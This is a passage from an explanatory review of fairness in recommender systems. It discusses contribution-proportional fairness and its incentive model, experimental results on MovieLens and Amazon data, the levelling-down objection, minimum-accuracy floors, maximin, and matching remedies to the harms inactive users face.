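- the average training loss on those interactions, with the sign reversed, so that a record the model fits well scores higher
- the average size of the gradient that each interaction produces

The loss and gradient measures partly cancel out. With the loss that Zhang, Fang and Sun use, an interaction that the model already predicts well has a low loss and a small gradient, so it raises the loss measure and lowers the gradient measure. The loss measure favours users whose choices the model finds easy to predict, who probably tend to have mainstream tastes. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, data from active users with unpopular tastes helped others most. None of the three measures shows how much other users' accuracy would fall without a user's data. Zhang, Fang and Sun describe the score as a proxy that depends on the model, and say that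 it doesn't measure a user's worth or entitlement.

CPFR, a method for training recommenders, sorts users into 10 to 20 groups by contribution score and applies two criteria. A group with a higher average contribution should get average accuracy at least as high as any group with a lower one, and users within a group should get similar accuracy. A recommender that was equally accurate for everyone would meet the first criterion, which rules out only lower accuracy for a higher-contributing group. CPFR adds two penalties to the training loss, one for groups whose accuracy is in the wrong order and one for differences in accuracy within groups.

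The incentive argument uses a game with *N* identical users. Each chooses how much data *c* to give, at a cost φ(*c*) that rises ever more steeply. Total accuracy *A* grows with the total data *C*, but by less and less. Zhang, Fang and Sun compare two ways to divide it:

$$\text{equal: } p=\frac{A(C)}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{proportional: } p=\frac{c}{C}\,A(C)$$

Under the equal rule, a user who gives more data gets only 1/*N* of the resulting improvement. Under the proportional rule, the user also gets a larger share of the total. Zhang, Fang and Sun prove that, in equilibrium, users give more data and total accuracy is higher under the proportional rule.

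The invented example below assumes 100 users, $A=\sqrt{C}$ and $\varphi=c^2/2$. The last row shows the contribution that would leave users best off if they could agree on it.

| Rule | Data per user | Total accuracy | Net benefit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.006 | 0.79 | 0.008 |
| Proportional | 0.215 | 4.63 | 0.023 |
| Best for all | 0.136 | 3.68 | 0.028 |

The proportional rule does far better than the equal rule, but under it users give more data than is good for them, because part of each user's reward comes out of the other users' shares.

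The game assumes that all users are identical, so in equilibrium they all give and receive the same amount, and none are inactive. It also assumes that nobody can leave and that a larger share of accuracy for one user means a smaller share for the others. The equal rule further assumes that a user's data doesn't particularly improve that user's own recommendations. In an ordinary recommender it does, so active users already have some reward for giving data. CPFR encourages only the right order among groups, not proportional shares.

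The experiments used recorded data, so they couldn't test whether users would respond by giving more data. The table compares each base model before and after CPFR. The correlation, recalculated from Zhang, Fang and Sun's rescaled scores, is between the groups' ranks by contribution and their ranks by accuracy.

| Data and model | NDCG@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, NCF | 0.363 → 0.346 | −0.03 → 0.12 |
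| MovieLens-100K, DCN | 0.334 → 0.319 | −0.14 → −0.01 |
| MovieLens-100K, DeepFM | 0.336 → 0.330 | −0.31 → 0.16 |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 0.395 → 0.393 | 0.26 → 0.34 |
| MovieLens-1M, DCN | 0.411 → 0.349 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| MovieLens-1M, DeepFM | 0.379 → 0.375 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Amazon office, NCF | 0.230 → 0.213 | 0.11 → 0.25 |
| Amazon office, DCN | 0.247 → 0.241 | −0.20 → −0.16 |
| Amazon office, DeepFM | 0.247 → 0.242 | −0.13 → −0.07 |

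CPFR always moved the order in the intended direction, though sometimes by very little, and it always lowered overall accuracy. Many of the changes are smaller than the variation between repeat runs. Zhang, Fang and Sun don't report accuracy for each group, so it is unclear whether the low-contribution groups lost accuracy. They write that CPFR stayed within 3% of the accuracy of FairNS, a rival method, but with NCF on the office data, CPFR's NDCG@10 was 0.104 and FairNS's was 0.231.

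In five of the nine cases, the base model gave slightly better recommendations to groups that contributed less, the opposite of the gap Li and colleagues found. The test design may explain some of the difference. It holds out one item per user, which removes the advantage F1@10 gives to users with long records, and excludes users with fewer than ten interactions. The contribution score also measures more than activity.

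Zhang, Fang and Sun limit their principle to feedback that users give voluntarily, and mean it to complement equality-based fairness. They add that service quality shouldn't fall below a reasonable minimum for users who contribute little, since they may be new, have limited access or value privacy. CPFR's training loss has no term for such a minimum, so a platform would have to add one.

### Testing the two claims about incentives

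Hashimoto and colleagues consider whether users decide to stay, which depends on how good the service is, while Zhang, Fang and Sun consider how much data users decide to give, which depends on how much the service improves when they give more. Both arguments could be right, and a service could give newcomers good recommendations and improve them as their records grow. The arguments conflict when a service closes the accuracy gap between active and inactive users by making active users' recommendations worse.

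It is hard to tell from records of past behaviour which effect is larger, because a strong interest in films could cause active users both to get better recommendations and to stay longer. A service would need to improve the lists of randomly chosen inactive users and see whether more of them come back. It could also give randomly chosen active users the worse lists that a fairness constraint would produce, and see whether they click, rate or buy less. Detecting a one-point change in monthly retention, from 70% to 71%, takes about 33,000 users in each group by the usual statistical standards. Since active users are 5% of the total, a service would need more than 1.3 million users to run a test of that size on them.

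A service that already re-ranks under a constraint could more easily compare the later activity of users just above and just below the 5% cutoff between active and inactive users. These users have almost the same records but get opposite adjustments, so any difference would probably come from the recommendation lists. This would only measure the effect on users near the cutoff.

Narrowing the accuracy gap would also improve the service's data if many more inactive users stayed and active users barely reacted. If active users gave much less data, everyone's recommendations could get worse. Better recommendations encourage people to give data only if they notice the improvement, which a service could test by telling some users about it and not others.

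### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, traces the philosophical objection against it to Derek Parfit. The objection targets telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. On this view, equality removes that badness even if nobody gains, as when a recommender has zero accuracy for every user.

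Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) applied the objection to machine learning, observing that methods for enforcing fairness often increase the harm to some groups, as *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) recounts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found this happening at Meta. To comply with a legal settlement, Meta had changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities. The change reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement didn't require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

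Li and colleagues' re-ranking made recommendations more accurate for inactive users and less accurate for active ones, so it isn't pure levelling down. But the gain didn't depend on the loss, because users' lists don't compete with each other. A service could keep the new lists for inactive users and restore the old ones for active users. For NeuMF on groceries, overall F1@10 would then rise from 14.51 to about 16.8, compared with 15.48 under the full re-ranking. The gap between the two groups would narrow from 23.5 points to only 21.0, compared with 5.8 under the full re-ranking. Most of the reported improvement in fairness therefore came from lowering active users' accuracy, which helped nobody directly.

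One reply to the levelling down objection is that equality is only one value among several, so making some users worse off without helping others can be better in one respect and worse overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard response to the claim that egalitarians must sometimes favour levelling down, and argues that it is inadequate. Another reply is that equality concerns how an institution treats people, not whether the resulting distribution is good. On this view, an inactive user could have a complaint even if correcting the treatment helped nobody. This reply is more convincing for a public job service than for a film service, where inactive users get worse recommendations mostly because the service has less data about them.

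Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give group comparisons a more modest role. They argue that because no real system achieves its ideal distribution, researchers should also check whether one group bears most of the shortfall. A gap between active and inactive users would then be a reason to look for a structural cause, and narrowing the gap without finding that cause would hide evidence of it.

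*Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that some levelling down is unavoidable when a resource is limited. If an employer can interview only 50 people, interviewing more from one group means interviewing fewer from another. Recommender systems rarely face such a limit, though one that recommends hotel rooms or jobs may run out of places.

### Minimum standards and the worst-off group

A minimum standard requires every group to reach a set level of accuracy but allows any gap between groups above that level. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the underlying view, sufficientarianism, with an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive and only forty units exist. If everyone received four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

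In Li and colleagues' optimisation problem, a service could replace the limit on UGF with a floor τ on the inactive group's average:

$$\max_W \sum_{i,j}S_{ij}W_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i\in Z_2}M(W_i)\ge\tau$$

In the earlier example with three users, setting the UGF limit to zero removed the active user's relevant item without giving one to anyone else. A floor of 1 for the inactive group gives all three users a relevant item. Meeting the floor requires only changes that help inactive users, so active users' lists can stay the same. The service still has to estimate relevance and set a floor that users with few hidden items can reach.

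A service that does care about equal accuracy can combine it with a minimum accuracy for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that this makes levelling down impossible. In the three-user example, requiring a UGF of zero and no group average below its original value also gives everyone a relevant item.

Maximin, the rule behind worst-group training, makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues link their method to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which applies this idea to social institutions, and acknowledge the objection that it is extremely risk-averse. Suppose a change raises inactive users' accuracy from 0.120 to 0.125 and lowers active users' accuracy from 0.30 to 0.20. If 5% of users are active, average accuracy falls slightly. The change is still an improvement under maximin, because losses among active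 users don't count as long as their accuracy stays above that of inactive users.

Maximin is also harder to audit. Hertweck and colleagues point out that an outsider can check equality or a minimum standard from the results alone, whereas checking maximin requires knowing what else the system could have achieved.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, argue that the choice among such objectives should depend on the harm in question. In most domains, one user's good recommendations don't use up anyone else's. They therefore see unequal accuracy as a symptom, and the harm itself as some users not getting good recommendations. Training to minimise the difference risks putting users in competition with each other, and they cite Li and colleagues' results as an example of a large loss for one group. (The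 group that lost was the active 5%, although Ekstrand and Pera call it the majority.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. A user could make the comparative complaint that her recommendations are worse than someone else's, or the non-comparative complaint that they are bad. Levelling down, which means making active users' recommendations less accurate to match those of inactive users, addresses only the comparative complaint, and few inactive users are likely to know how accurate other people's recommendations are.

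Ekstrand and Pera recommend using measured gaps to find problems, then fixing the cause. If a music service does badly in one region because it has poor data on local songs, better data may help more than a new loss function. Sometimes the answer is a separate product, such as Spotify Kids, because adults produce most of the data and children want different things. Blind users may be inactive because a site doesn't work with screen readers, and re-ranking their lists won't help.

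The remedy for inactive users depends on whether the main cause is the scarcity of their data or the dominance of active users. If it is scarcity, a service can ask newcomers a few questions, rely more on item descriptions, or borrow information from similar users. Ekstrand and Pera warn that a metric may not measure usefulness equally well for all groups, so a service should check that a gap in F1@10 reflects worse recommendations before trying to close it.
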